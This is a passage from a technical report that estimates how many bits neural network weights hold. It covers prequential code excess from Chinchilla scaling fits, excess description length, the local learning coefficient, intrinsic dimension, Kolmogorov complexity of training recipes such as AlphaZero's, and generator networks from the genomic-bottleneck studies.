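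*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published plot and found that the original fit was poor. The optimizer had stopped too early, and the published exponents had been rounded too coarsely. With the new values, B = 2,085 and β = 0.3658, the data term at the end of training is 0.075 nats per token. The average loss over training exceeds the final loss by β/(1−β) = 0.577 times that amount, which is 0.043 nats or 0.063 bits per token. Chinchilla had 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives 1.25 bits per parameter.

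The table repeats the calculation with other fits. The coefficients come from the papers, but none calculates the excess, so the last two columns were calculated for this report. For the 2026 fits, B applies to token counts in billions.

| Source of the fit | B | β | Excess, bits per token | Excess, bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.092 | 1.83 |
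| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.082 | 1.64 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2,085 | 0.3658 | 0.063 | 1.25 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, fit to logarithm of loss | 1.057 | 0.4430 | 0.049 | 0.98 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, fit to loss | 1.051 | 0.4587 | 0.046 | 0.93 |

The results differ by a factor of two, although all the fits describe the same set of experiments. The lowest values come from *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), which used 217 training runs of less than 10²¹ FLOP each. Training Chinchilla took about 600 times that much compute, so these fits extrapolate far beyond their data.

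The calculation also assumes that the power law holds from the first token. It cannot, since the formula gives a far too high loss at the start. But the error is small, because with the coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues, the first billion tokens contribute less than 3% of the excess.

The assumption about the learning rate matters more. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to the final losses of separate runs, and the learning rate in each had fallen by the end. Partway through a long run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is above the value the formula predicts. The calculated excess therefore applies to a receiver who trains a new network from scratch for each successive stretch of text. Someone who followed Chinchilla's single training run would measure a larger excess.

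### Why the excess is not a file size

Chinchilla's excess is about 88 billion bits, or 1.25 bits per parameter, but a sender cannot use this method to transmit the weights in that few bits. The receiver needs the whole prequential message to rebuild them, and the sender cannot separate the excess from the rest. The formula gives a final loss of about 2.85 bits per token, so the text adds about 4 trillion bits, and the excess is about 2% of the total.

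For someone who has to send the text anyway, sending the weights first at 16 bits each would add 1.12 trillion bits to the message. Sending them at four bits each would add 280 billion, plus a little more because the predictions would be worse. The prequential code adds only 88 billion but takes a great deal of computation.

The excess can also be larger than the amount of information the weights can hold. For a network with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula from Besiroglu and colleagues gives 49 bits per parameter, three times the stored precision of 16 bits. The exact number means little because the training data of current models differ from Chinchilla's, but the formula doesn't limit the result to 16 bits.

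Suppose a fact takes 20 bits to state, and a network has to see it 100 times before learning it. The sender sends 20 bits each time, so the excess grows by 2,000 bits, but the weights still hold only 20 bits about the fact. A perfect learner could average the predictions of every possible 16-bit setting of the weights. Because the final network's setting is included in this average, the excess would be at most 16 bits per parameter. Any excess above that must come from inefficient learning.

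The excess per parameter also varies. With 20 tokens per parameter, the same formula gives 2.9 bits per parameter for a network with 7 billion parameters and 1.25 for Chinchilla. A value between 1 and 2 bits is close to the 2 bits per parameter that biography networks stored, but the agreement depends on the size of the network and the length of training, so it does not independently support that figure.

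### Excess description length, regret and epiplexity

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines the same kind of difference for real training runs. Excess description length (EDL) is the prequential code length of the training labels minus the code length the final network would give an equal number of new labels. One can measure the first term from the losses logged during the first pass through the data, and the second from a test set. The paper also divides EDL by the number of trainable parameters to check whether a small adapter can store what the network learns in fine-tuning.

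An older measure, surplus description length, compares the message with the lowest loss the network could reach instead of the loss it did reach. For Chinchilla, using the coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues, the surplus is 3.4 bits per parameter, while the excess is 1.25. The lowest possible loss is usually unknown, so Donoway and colleagues replaced it with the test loss.

EDL is provably non-negative on average as long as training steps do not, on average, make predictions on new data worse. In toy models, random labels give an EDL near zero, while a single informative example can remove many bits of uncertainty about a rule. Learning about rare inputs adds little to a network's expected improvement on new data, so EDL shares perplexity's weakness of giving little weight to rare facts.

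Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, subtract the final network's code length on the training labels from the prequential code length. They call the result the prequential regret. Unlike EDL, it includes memorized information that doesn't help on new data. Suppose a network memorizes 1,000 random yes-or-no labels perfectly but gives even odds on new examples. The prequential code takes at least about 1,000 bits, since random labels are unpredictable. Encoding the memorized labels with the final network takes no bits, so the regret is also about 1,000 bits. Encoding 1,000 new labels would take 1,000 bits, so the EDL is about zero.

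Blier and Ollivier argued informally that a prequential message contains a description of the network, because the receiver ends up with the network. Yang and colleagues point out that the message encodes only labels, not weights, so the claim needs a proof. They prove that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the regret is on average an upper limit on the number of bits needed to describe the trained weights.

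The reason is easiest to see when the random seed is fixed, because the weights then depend only on the labels. Describing the weights therefore takes no more bits, on average, than sending the labels prequentially. If the final network fits the labels perfectly, the regret is the entire prequential code length. The proof uses an ideal code that gives short codewords to weights the training procedure is likely to produce. Using this code requires both the training inputs and the procedure.

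In tests on CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100, the regret and the generalization error had correlations above 0.9. The proof does not cover the Chinchilla example, because a language model that still needs 2.85 bits per token is far from fitting its training text perfectly.

The training data can also be measured this way. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) introduces epiplexity, a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from a dataset. It excludes whatever looks random to that observer. For example, an observer who cannot find the seed of a pseudorandom number generator has nothing to learn from its output. Shannon entropy and the length of the shortest program assume an observer with unlimited computing power, and neither separates useful structure from noise.

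The paper gives practical ways to estimate epiplexity and reports that the estimates differ between data sources and track performance on later tasks. Epiplexity's main use is choosing training data. It depends on the observer as well as the data, so it does not assign a fixed number of bits to a dataset, let alone to a network's parameters.

### The local learning coefficient

Another approach is to ask how precisely the weights must be set. If one in every 1,024 possible settings gives an acceptable loss, ten bits are enough to identify the acceptable region. More generally, if V(ε) is the fraction of possible settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, describing the weights takes about log₂(1/V(ε)) bits.

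A theorem from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Watanabe developed, gives the rate at which this region shrinks. For small ε, V(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. The number of bits therefore grows as

λ log₂(1/ε),

and λ is called the learning coefficient. Suppose a network has two weights, and we make the tolerance 16 times as strict.

- If the added loss is w₁² + w₂², the acceptable region is a disc whose area shrinks 16-fold. This takes four more bits, and λ = 1.
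- If the added loss is w₁², the second weight has no effect. The region is a strip whose width shrinks fourfold, which takes two more bits, and λ = ½.
- If the added loss is w₁⁴, the bottom of the valley is flatter still. The strip only halves in width, which takes one more bit, and λ = ¼.

When all d parameters affect the loss as they do in the disc, λ = d/2. Each parameter needs one more bit for every fourfold cut in the added loss, the same rule as for rounding numbers drawn from a bell curve. Neural networks have many redundant directions, so their λ can be much smaller than d/2.

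Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connected this to description length by proving that a two-part code exists whose length above the ideal grows as λ log n for n data items. Classical theory has d/2 in place of λ. With a million parameters and MNIST's 60,000 labels, the classical term is 7.9 million bits, nearly 2,000 times the 4,100 bits that Blier and Ollivier needed in total. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the source of the data exactly, which is unlikely for human language.

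Researchers estimate a trained network's local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes the region around its weights. They repeatedly make random changes to the weights, biased towards lower loss, while keeping them near their trained values, and record the average rise in loss. A large rise means a narrow region and a high LLC.

Urdshals and colleagues compared this estimate with rounding in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the added loss within 0.5, or about 0.7 bits per token if the loss is in nats. Checkpoints with a higher LLC needed more levels, and over much of training a straight-line fit explained 98% of the variation.

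Several things weaken this result. The researchers left some checkpoints out of the fits. The tolerance is also large, closer to the damage from two-bit rounding than to that from four-bit rounding, although they report similar results with other tolerances. Both the LLC and the number of levels rose during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. The falling learning rate discussed earlier may also account for part of the rise.

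The LLC cannot yet give a number of bits per parameter. The formula describes how the number of bits grows as the tolerance shrinks, but it leaves out a constant that may be large. Urdshals and colleagues also warn that the estimates depend on the settings of the random search and probably differ from the true values. Their result supports comparing checkpoints of the same network by LLC more than it supports any absolute count of bits.

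### Intrinsic dimension and generalization bounds

If most directions in the space of weights are redundant, training might need only a few of them. To test this, Li and colleagues (2018) fixed a network's random starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix W with k columns, then trained only k numbers φ:

θ = θ₀ + Wφ.

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest k that reaches a chosen performance, in their case about 90% of what full training achieves. A receiver can rebuild θ₀ and W from a random seed, so the sender transmits only φ.

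For LeNet on MNIST, k = 290 was enough for 90% accuracy, which takes 9,280 bits at 32 bits per number. On CIFAR-10, the network needed 2,900 numbers, or 92,800 bits, to reach about 70%. Both results are much less accurate than Blier and Ollivier's prequential networks, which reached 99.5% and 93.3%. The bit counts also leave out the bits needed to correct the network's mistakes. If the MNIST network gave its top answer a probability of 90% every time and divided the rest equally, the labels would take another 47,000 bits. Using fewer bits for each of the 290 numbers might shorten the description of the network, but nobody in these experiments looked for the best precision.

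Fine-tuning has an even smaller intrinsic dimension. Urdshals and colleagues cite an experiment in which 200 numbers were enough to adapt RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, to 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance. At 32 bits each, those numbers take up 800 bytes. But the receiver must already have RoBERTa, so the 800 bytes describe only what fine-tuning adds for one task.

Short descriptions also provide guarantees about performance on new data. Take a single network, chosen before anyone sees the m training examples. The chance that its training error is more than t below its true error is at most e^(−2mt²). A description of k bits can pick out at most 2ᵏ networks, so the chance that any of them is that misleading is at most 2ᵏ e^(−2mt²). Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives

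true error ≤ training error + √[(k ln 2 + ln 20)/(2m)],

which holds with 95% confidence for whichever of these networks training selects.

For the 9,280-bit LeNet and 60,000 digits, the square root is 0.23. If its training error is about 10%, its true error is at most about 33%. This is a weak guarantee for a network that gets about 90% of new digits right, but it rules out chance performance. With 400,000 bits, the size of the compressed network in the earlier table, the square root is 1.5, so the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. The bound is also useless for the 92,800-bit CIFAR-10 network, where the square root is 0.80 and the error is about 30%, for a total of about 110%.

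Zhou and colleagues applied bounds of this kind to ImageNet classifiers in 2018, and Lotfi and colleagues extended them to language models in 2024. The simple bound requires independent examples, but neighbouring tokens in a document depend on each other. If we count whole documents as the examples instead, m becomes much smaller and the network has to fit into far fewer bits. In either case, compressing the network tightens the bound only if its training error stays low, so the best guarantee may be for a network that is less accurate than the one people would use.

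## Counting the training recipe instead of the weights

The receiver of a prequential message rebuilds the weights by repeating the training, so the message has to include the training data. If the receiver already has the data, or can generate them, the training program is enough. That program can be thousands of times shorter than the weights. Researchers disagree about whether its length is the amount of information the weights hold.

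### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a file x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops:

K(x) = min {|p| : U(p) = x},

where |p| is the length of the program p, and U is the reference machine, the computer or programming language that runs it. The conditional version, K(x|y), is the shortest length when the program can read another file, y, for free. The first billion binary digits of π look random, and ordinary compression cannot shrink them, but a program of a few hundred bytes can print them. Their Kolmogorov complexity is therefore tiny.

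The choice of reference machine changes K(x) by at most a constant. A program for machine A also runs on machine B if we put an interpreter for A in front of it, so switching machines adds at most the interpreter's length. Mathematicians can usually ignore this constant because it does not grow with x, but for a single file it can be most of the count. For example, a machine could have the weights of Llama-3-8B built in and print them when given the one-bit program 1, so their complexity on that machine would be one bit. A useful count needs a simple machine chosen without looking at the weights.

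No program can compute K(x) for every file, and lower bounds are almost as hard to obtain. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* cites a theorem by Chaitin that, for any given system of axioms, there is a constant such that no proof can show that a specific file's complexity exceeds it. The constant is often no more than a few thousand bits, so nobody can expect to prove that a particular network needs even a megabyte to describe.

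Training gives an upper limit, because the code, settings, seed and data of a deterministic run together describe the weights completely:

K(weights) ≤ |code| + |settings| + |seed| + K(data) + constant.

For a receiver who already has the data, the K(data) term disappears.

### A network that generates its own data

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced AlphaZero, which learns a board game from its rules without any human games. Training works as follows:

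1. The network starts with random weights. It takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the result.
2. The program plays games against itself. Before each move it explores possible continuations, using the network's outputs as a guide, and it picks moves that the search favoured.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs come closer to the search's preferences and the actual result.
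4. The updated network plays the next games.

After 700,000 updates, the chess version played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and lost none.

A 2020 version trained on 44 million games, according to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). At 80 moves per game and one byte per move, the games would take up 3.5 gigabytes, but the description can leave them out because the program generates them.

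The program is short. *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*, an outline posted by erenon (2018), is about 11 kilobytes, although it leaves out the rules of the game and the design of the network. It lists 22 numerical settings, which would fit in 88 bytes at 32 bits each. A working version by tmoer, *A Single-Player Alpha Zero Implementation in 250 Lines of Python*, would be about 10 kilobytes at 40 characters per line, but it handles only single-player games. The core of *AlphaZero.jl*, a more general implementation, is 2,000 lines, or about 80 kilobytes by the same estimate.

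A full recipe for chess might therefore take 20 to 100 kilobytes. The weights of such systems can exceed 20 megabytes, according to Marchete's *AlphaZero like implementation for Oware Abapa game (Codingame)*. A 20-megabyte file with 32-bit weights has 5 million parameters, so a 20-kilobyte recipe comes to 0.03 bits per parameter.

That figure depends mostly on the size of the network. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of parameters but changes only one number in the program, so the recipe's bits per parameter fall to about a quarter. Marchete's own network is small, about 80 kilobytes to fit a competition's size limit, so a recipe for it could be as long as the weights.

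### A network that learns from text

A language model's recipe must also include the training text, which the program cannot generate. Morris and colleagues describe a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they put at about 7 terabytes. That is less than half a byte per token. Plain text usually takes several bytes per token, though strong compression could bring it close to their figure. Even at 2 bits per token, the text would come to 3,750 bits per parameter.

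The table compares the two cases. The lengths of both programs are rough guesses.

| Network | Description | Length | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game player, 5 million parameters | 32-bit weights | 20 MB | 32 |
| Game player, 5 million parameters | Program, rules and seed | 20 kB | 0.03 |
| Language model, 8 billion parameters | 16-bit weights | 16 GB | 16 |
| Language model, 8 billion parameters | Program, seed and text | 7 TB | 7,000 |
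| Language model, 8 billion parameters | Program and seed, text already known | 100 kB | 0.0001 |

For the language model, the complete recipe, including the training text, is over 400 times as long as the weights, so it gives no useful upper limit on K(weights). Taking the text as given shortens the recipe by a factor of 70 million. Either convention is consistent, but the shorter recipe limits K(weights | data) instead.

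A receiver may also have a larger collection, such as a crawl of the web, but not know which of its documents the developers used. If they used 15 billion of 150 billion documents and no rule predicts the choice, identifying them takes 0.47 bits per document in the crawl. That is 8.8 bits per parameter, more than half the size of the weight file. If a program filtered the crawl, the recipe only has to include that program instead of a list of documents, but the program may itself contain a trained network.

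### Libraries, hardware and random numbers

Tmoer's 250 lines rely on TensorFlow, a software library for neural networks that takes up hundreds of megabytes. Counting the whole library would make the recipe much longer than the weights of a typical game-playing network. But the program uses only a small part of TensorFlow, which a programmer could probably replace with a few thousand lines. To reproduce the weights exactly, the receiver must also know how the chips round numbers, but those rules are short, and the receiver doesn't need the chips' full design. Libraries and hardware therefore probably add tens or hundreds of kilobytes to the shortest recipe. That could multiply the length of the game player's recipe several times but would make almost no difference to a recipe that includes 7 terabytes of text.

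The source of the random numbers can matter more. If a pseudorandom generator produces the starting weights, its seed describes them all. If they come from physical noise, there is probably no description shorter than the weights themselves. The same applies to the order of the data. A truly random shuffle of MNIST's 60,000 training digits takes log₂(60,000!), or about 866,000 bits, to describe, and training reshuffles them on every pass. Using physical noise instead of a seed can thus add megabytes to the exact description of a network without affecting how well it works. *SGD Through the Lens of Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) similarly notes that a network's weights can have high Kolmogorov complexity while the function it computes has low complexity.

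### Training runs that do not repeat exactly

Many training runs are not deterministic, even with a fixed seed. One reason is that rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078, so 1 + 0.003 rounds back to 1, and adding another 0.003 gives 1 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and 1 + 0.006 rounds up to 1.0078. A GPU splits long sums among many parallel units and may combine their results in a different order each time.

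AlphaZero has a larger source of variation. In erenon's outline, 5,000 processes play games in parallel and save them to a shared store, and the training process draws its examples from that store. Small differences in speed change which games are available at each step, which changes the weights and all later games. A sender could log the order in which the games arrived. Naming one of 5,000 processes takes 12.3 bits, so the log for 44 million games would take about 68 megabytes, more than three times the size of a 20-megabyte weight file. Compression would shorten the log, because the lengths of the games make the order partly predictable, but an exact description of the run would still take more than a few kilobytes.

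Small differences can grow during training. In experiments on linear mode connectivity, Frankle and colleagues found that a different data order was enough to send two copies of a large network to different low-loss regions if the copies separated early in training. They did not vary the hardware, so their experiments do not measure how much rounding differences alone change the weights.

Engineers can make a training run repeatable by fixing the order of additions and the timing of the parallel processes, which usually slows training, but they have to do so before the run starts. If a network came from a non-repeatable run, the shortest exact description anyone can produce may be the losslessly compressed weight file, at 10.6 to 11 bits per parameter. Repeating the recipe would produce a different network that probably works about as well.

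### Accepting an equally good network

If any network that works as well will do, much shorter descriptions may exist. Bernstein and Yue (2021), in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*, consider drawing random weights until a network happens to fit all the training labels. If a fraction P of random networks fit, this takes 1/P draws on average, and with a probability above 99.9% it takes fewer than 1,000/P. The sender can describe the successful network by the seed and the number of the draw, which takes at most

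log₂(1/P) + 10 bits,

because log₂ 1,000 is about 10. If one random network in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ fits the labels, the description takes about 1,010 bits plus the seed, regardless of how many weights the network has. Bernstein and Yue also derived an upper limit on log₂(1/P) for infinitely wide classifiers. The limit depends on the architecture and the data and remains finite although the number of weights is infinite, so the bits per parameter fall to zero.

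The receiver could easily produce the right draw. Some random number generators compute their thousandth number directly by encrypting the number 1,000 with the seed, so one with a long enough counter could jump straight to the draw it needs. But the sender would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ networks to find that draw, which no computer could ever do. The argument proves that a short description is likely to exist but doesn't provide a way to find it.

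### Limits on computing time

Critics object that counting the recipe treats a stored answer and a long calculation as equivalent. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* makes this objection about AlphaZero, arguing that a receiver with limited computing power cannot use a description of the algorithm in place of the result of thousands of hours of computation.

Resource-bounded complexity counts only programs that run within a set limit on resources such as time. The simplest version, Kᵗ(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, or 7.2 × 10²³ for the language model above. Copying out its 16-gigabyte weight file takes only about 10¹¹ steps, if each bit takes one step. A receiver who has the text can use the training recipe only if t is at least about 10²⁴. With a smaller t, the receiver needs the weights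 themselves or a compressed version that is quick to unpack. The same network can therefore have a complexity of 100 kilobytes or several gigabytes, depending on t.

Levin proposed adding the time to the length instead of setting a limit. His measure is the smallest value of

|p| + log₂ t,

over all programs p that print x, where t is the number of steps p takes. The logarithm makes sense for someone who searches through programs by trial and error. One more bit of length doubles the number of programs to try, so it costs the searcher as much as doubling the time allowed for each program. But the charge is very small. Retraining the language model adds log₂(7.2 × 10²³), or 79 bits, to a recipe of 800,000 bits. Levin's measure does rule out absurdly long calculations, such as the search through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ random networks, which would add about 1,000 bits, but it hardly affects any calculation that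 people can actually run. Anyone who thinks that training creates information needs a strict time limit or a different measure.

Pseudorandom weights have a short description even under a strict time limit, because the program that generates them is short and fast. Epiplexity avoids this problem by counting these weights as random.

### Replacing the text with generated text

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* describes another kind of recipe, requential coding, which the receiver can follow without the original corpus. A teacher network trains on the real text, and a student network then trains on text that the teacher generates. The receiver trains an identical copy of the student on the same generated text. The sender has to tell the receiver what that text is, but any typical sample from the teacher will do.

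This freedom saves most of the bits. If the teacher and the student made identical predictions, both sides could draw the text from the student using shared random numbers, and the sender would need to send almost nothing. If the predictions differ, the sender can guide the choice of text with a message of about

KL(teacher‖student)

bits at each step, plus a small overhead. The total is roughly the area between the loss curves of the teacher and the student. At the end, the receiver has the student's exact weights and has done about as much computation as an ordinary training run. The sender's work takes 2 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

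Unlike prequential coding, this method sends a network without the text, and in the paper's comparisons its code was typically several times shorter than the prequential excess. If that ratio held for Chinchilla, whose excess was 1.25 bits per parameter, an equally good student might need only a few tenths of a bit per parameter. This is speculative, because the ratio depends on the dataset and training settings, and the student would have to match Chinchilla. The method is less promising for small networks trained on a lot of text. For a network with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the excess was 49 bits per parameter, so even a code several times shorter might take more bits than rounding each weight to four bits.

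### Whether the recipe measures what a network knows

The case for the recipe is simple. If a receiver can compute the weights from 20 kilobytes, the other 20 megabytes are redundant by definition. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so AlphaZero's training only works out some of their consequences. Algorithmic information theory has a general result to this effect. Applying a function f to an input x adds no more than the description of f:

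K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + constant.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* accepts the mathematics but says that concluding AlphaZero has learned little or nothing "is clearly missing the mark". If the number of training steps is changed from 700,000 to 1, the recipe stays about the same length, but the resulting network can barely play. The recipe's length therefore cannot distinguish a strong network from a weak one.

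Similarly, in the paper's experiments with cellular automata, networks learned very different amounts from data generated by almost identical programs. An automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a rule updates each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits identify any of them. The researchers trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 updates. The models quickly learned all there was to learn from rule 15 and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as they picked up more structure.

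The conflict is clearest in memorization tests. Morris and colleagues measured 25.1 million bits of memorized random tokens in a network with 6.86 million parameters. If the tokens came from a pseudorandom generator, as is usual in such experiments, a short program and a seed can reproduce both the data and the weights. By the recipe count the network holds a few kilobytes, but someone with the network but not the seed can recover about three megabytes of data from it.

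Taking the data as given also means that a network trained on real labels and one trained on random labels have recipes of the same length, even though only the first learned something that applies to new examples. The previous section's guarantees about new data require a description that does not use the training examples, so they do not apply to these recipes.

These objections show that the length of the recipe does not measure what a trained network has learned, but it can still measure what the designers had to specify. AlphaZero's designers had to find the right program and settings, and the recipe's length indicates how large a space of programs they were searching. Silver and colleagues used nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, so most of what they found carried over from one game to the next. It is natural to compare the length of one recipe with that of another, such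 as a genome. However, a recipe's length does not give a fixed number of bits per parameter, because making the network wider lowers that number.

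## Producing a large network's weights from a small one

A training recipe is short because the receiver does most of the computation. A generator network, another kind of short description, is a small network that calculates a larger network's weights directly, without training data. This is closer to what a genome has to do, since many animals have complicated abilities soon after birth. Spiders, for example, can build webs without being taught, so their genomes must somehow specify the necessary circuits.

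Koulakov, Shuvaev and Zador (2021) turned this idea into an experiment in the preprint *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, and Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) published an expanded version under the same title. They compare the size of a genome with the number of bits needed to list the connections between neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for each possible connection takes about 90,000 bits, far fewer than the 200 million in its genome. The human cortex has about 10 billion neurons, and they estimate that listing its connections would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, over 100,000 times as many as the human genome holds. They call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck and conclude that the genome must contain wiring rules instead of a list of connections.

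In ScienceBlog's *AI Scientists Unlock Nature's Data Compression Secret*, Koulakov puts the compression ratio at 400,000 and says that technology cannot yet match it. But the genome achieves this ratio only if it determines every connection. Experience shapes many of them, so the genome needs to specify much less than the full wiring diagram.

### Turning a pair of labels into a weight

The method gives each neuron in the large network a short binary label. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the large network has 784 inputs (one per pixel), 800 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, and each label has ten bits. A pixel's label gives its row and column in a Gray code, in which neighbouring numbers differ by one bit. The hidden neurons' labels are the binary numbers from 1 to 800.

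The generator takes the labels of two neurons, 20 bits in all, and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on all 627,200 pairs of a pixel and a hidden neuron fills the first weight matrix. A second generator produces the other matrix, and a third produces the hidden neurons' biases (constants added to their inputs). The labels follow a fixed rule, so the description does not need to include them.

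Training alternates between the large network and the generators:

1. Give the large network random weights and train it on 10,000 images.
2. Train the generators to reproduce the resulting weights from the labels, as closely as their small size allows.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the generators' outputs and return to the training in step 1.

After 500 rounds, the researchers test the generated weights without further training. Repeating the steps matters because there is no reason to expect the weights of an ordinary trained network to follow a simple pattern. Each round moves the large network towards weights that a small generator can produce, while training on images keeps them useful.

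Gradients could also pass from the classification error through the generated weights to the generators, training both at once. Koulakov, Shuvaev and colleagues (2022), in a revised preprint with the same title, found this inefficient because the generators must regenerate every weight for each small batch of images.

The nine-layer network for CIFAR-10's small photographs needed another change, because it could not learn with the weights that untrained generators produced. The researchers therefore mixed the generated weights with directly trained ones, whose share in round n was e^(−n/20). By round 100, that share was less than 1%.

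### Counting the compression in bits

Shuvaev and colleagues define the compression factor as the number of parameters in the large network divided by the number in its generators. The table shows the results before any further learning. BeamRider is a video game, and HalfCheetah is a simulated animal that has to run. The last column is based on an assumed 32 bits per generator parameter.

| Task | Parameters in large network | Parameters in generators | Compression factor | Generated network | Ordinary training | Bits per original parameter |
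|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322 | 94% | 98% | 0.10 |
| MNIST | 636,010 | 1,353 | 470 | 91% | 98% | 0.07 |
| MNIST | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038 | 79% | 98% | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92 | 76% | 89% | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 9,378 | 146 | 72% | 89% | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 361 | 56% | 89% | 0.09 |
| BeamRider | 3.3 million | about 900 | 3,571 | near trained score | – | 0.009 |
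| HalfCheetah | 6,092 | about 1,200 | 4.9 | near trained score | – | 6.5 |

At 322-fold compression, the MNIST network makes three times as many errors as the original, and at 1,038-fold about ten times as many. On CIFAR-10, even the mildest compression more than doubles the error rate. The BeamRider network loses little at a much higher compression factor, but ordinary training only doubled a random network's score on that game, so the generators had less to preserve. Shuvaev and colleagues report similar results on another video game, SpaceInvaders, and excellent compression on two larger image collections, ImageNet-1K and Caltech-256.

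The compression factor depends heavily on the size of the original network, so a wastefully large original makes any generator look better. HalfCheetah's generators have more parameters than the smallest ones for BeamRider, but their compression factor is about 700 times lower because the network they replace is tiny. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) reports that a plain MNIST classifier with no hidden layer and only 7,840 weights reaches 93% accuracy. The generators with 1,973 parameters do slightly better with a quarter as many numbers, a useful saving but far less than 322-fold.

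Comparing parameter counts also assumes that both networks need the same precision. If the original MNIST network worked with two bits per weight while the generators needed 32, the factor would fall from 322 to 20. The generators might also work with fewer than 32 bits, but Shuvaev and colleagues did not test this. Rounding errors could do more harm in a generator, since each of its parameters affects thousands of weights.

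The 1,973 parameters take up 7.9 kilobytes at 32 bits each, or 3.9 at 16. The smallest winning ticket for LeNet, described earlier, matches its full network's accuracy and would take up about 12 kilobytes if four-bit values are accurate enough. The generator's description is therefore shorter, but it loses accuracy, and the difference in size is much smaller than you would expect from the compression factor.

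### Further learning and new tasks

A generated network starts ahead of one with random weights but does not learn faster. On CIFAR-10, the two learning curves had the same shape, except that the generated network's began further along. In a control experiment on MNIST, Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights, and initial accuracy fell to chance. The generator had therefore captured the weights' arrangement as well as their typical size.

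Transferring the generators to a new task gave mixed results. Generators trained on MNIST slightly slowed a network's learning of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format. Generators trained on CIFAR-10 helped with photographs of house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did, although they have only about a hundredth as many parameters. When Koulakov and colleagues transferred only the first layer, the network reached 50% accuracy in about 3.2 passes through the data with generated weights and 4.8 with copied weights. Transferring only the last two layers was worse than starting from scratch. When they transferred from house numbers to CIFAR-10, they found no significant difference between generated and copied weights.

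The most striking benefit was in HalfCheetah, where networks trained in the ordinary way often earned their reward by tumbling or sliding upside down, while the generated ones ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the generated networks did poorly at first but adapted within several hundred attempts, much faster than the ordinary ones. Compression may have ruled out the stranger solutions, but this test used a network with only 6,092 parameters and a compression factor of 4.9.

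### Wiring rules based on genes

Barabási and colleagues used a simpler code based on how neurons find their partners. Each neuron expresses some set of genes to varying degrees, and the weight between two neurons depends on how strongly their genes interact:

W = X O Yᵀ.

Each row of X lists one input neuron's gene expression, each row of Y lists one output neuron's, and O gives the interaction between each pair of genes. With G genes, the product has rank at most G, so this is a form of low-rank factorization. Training passes gradients through W to adjust the expression levels and interactions directly.

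In this form the method compresses poorly. On the single-layer MNIST classifier, it needed nine genes and 90% of the original parameter count to match ordinary training. With five genes and half the parameters, accuracy was just above 80%. The classifier has only ten outputs, so the rank of its weight matrix cannot exceed ten.

Adding spatial structure reduces the number of parameters much further. Barabási and colleagues placed the neurons on a grid and made each gene's expression a bell-shaped patch, described by two coordinates and a width, so the number of parameters no longer depends on the number of neurons. A network with 784 inputs, 784 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has about 622,000 weights, and about 160 parameters were enough to generate a version with over 80% accuracy. This is a 4,000-fold compression, and at 32 bits each the parameters take up about 620 bytes.

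A code not based on biology did about as well. It forms each weight matrix by multiplying a fixed random matrix and a small trained one. This resembles the intrinsic-dimension experiments, where LeNet reached 90% accuracy on MNIST with 290 trained numbers. The extreme compression factors are therefore largely due to the task being easy.

The method also did less well on a better network. LeNet-5, a convolutional network, reuses the same small set of weights at every position in an image and reaches 98.95% on MNIST with 61,706 parameters. Barabási and colleagues removed the weight sharing, which they consider unbiological, and this raised the count to 423,038. Their code then reached 96.7% with 29,457 parameters. That is a compression factor of 14 relative to the expanded network but only 2 relative to the standard one, with three times the standard network's error rate. On CIFAR-10, their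 version scored slightly higher than the standard network with the same number of parameters, at 52.5% compared with 50.6%.

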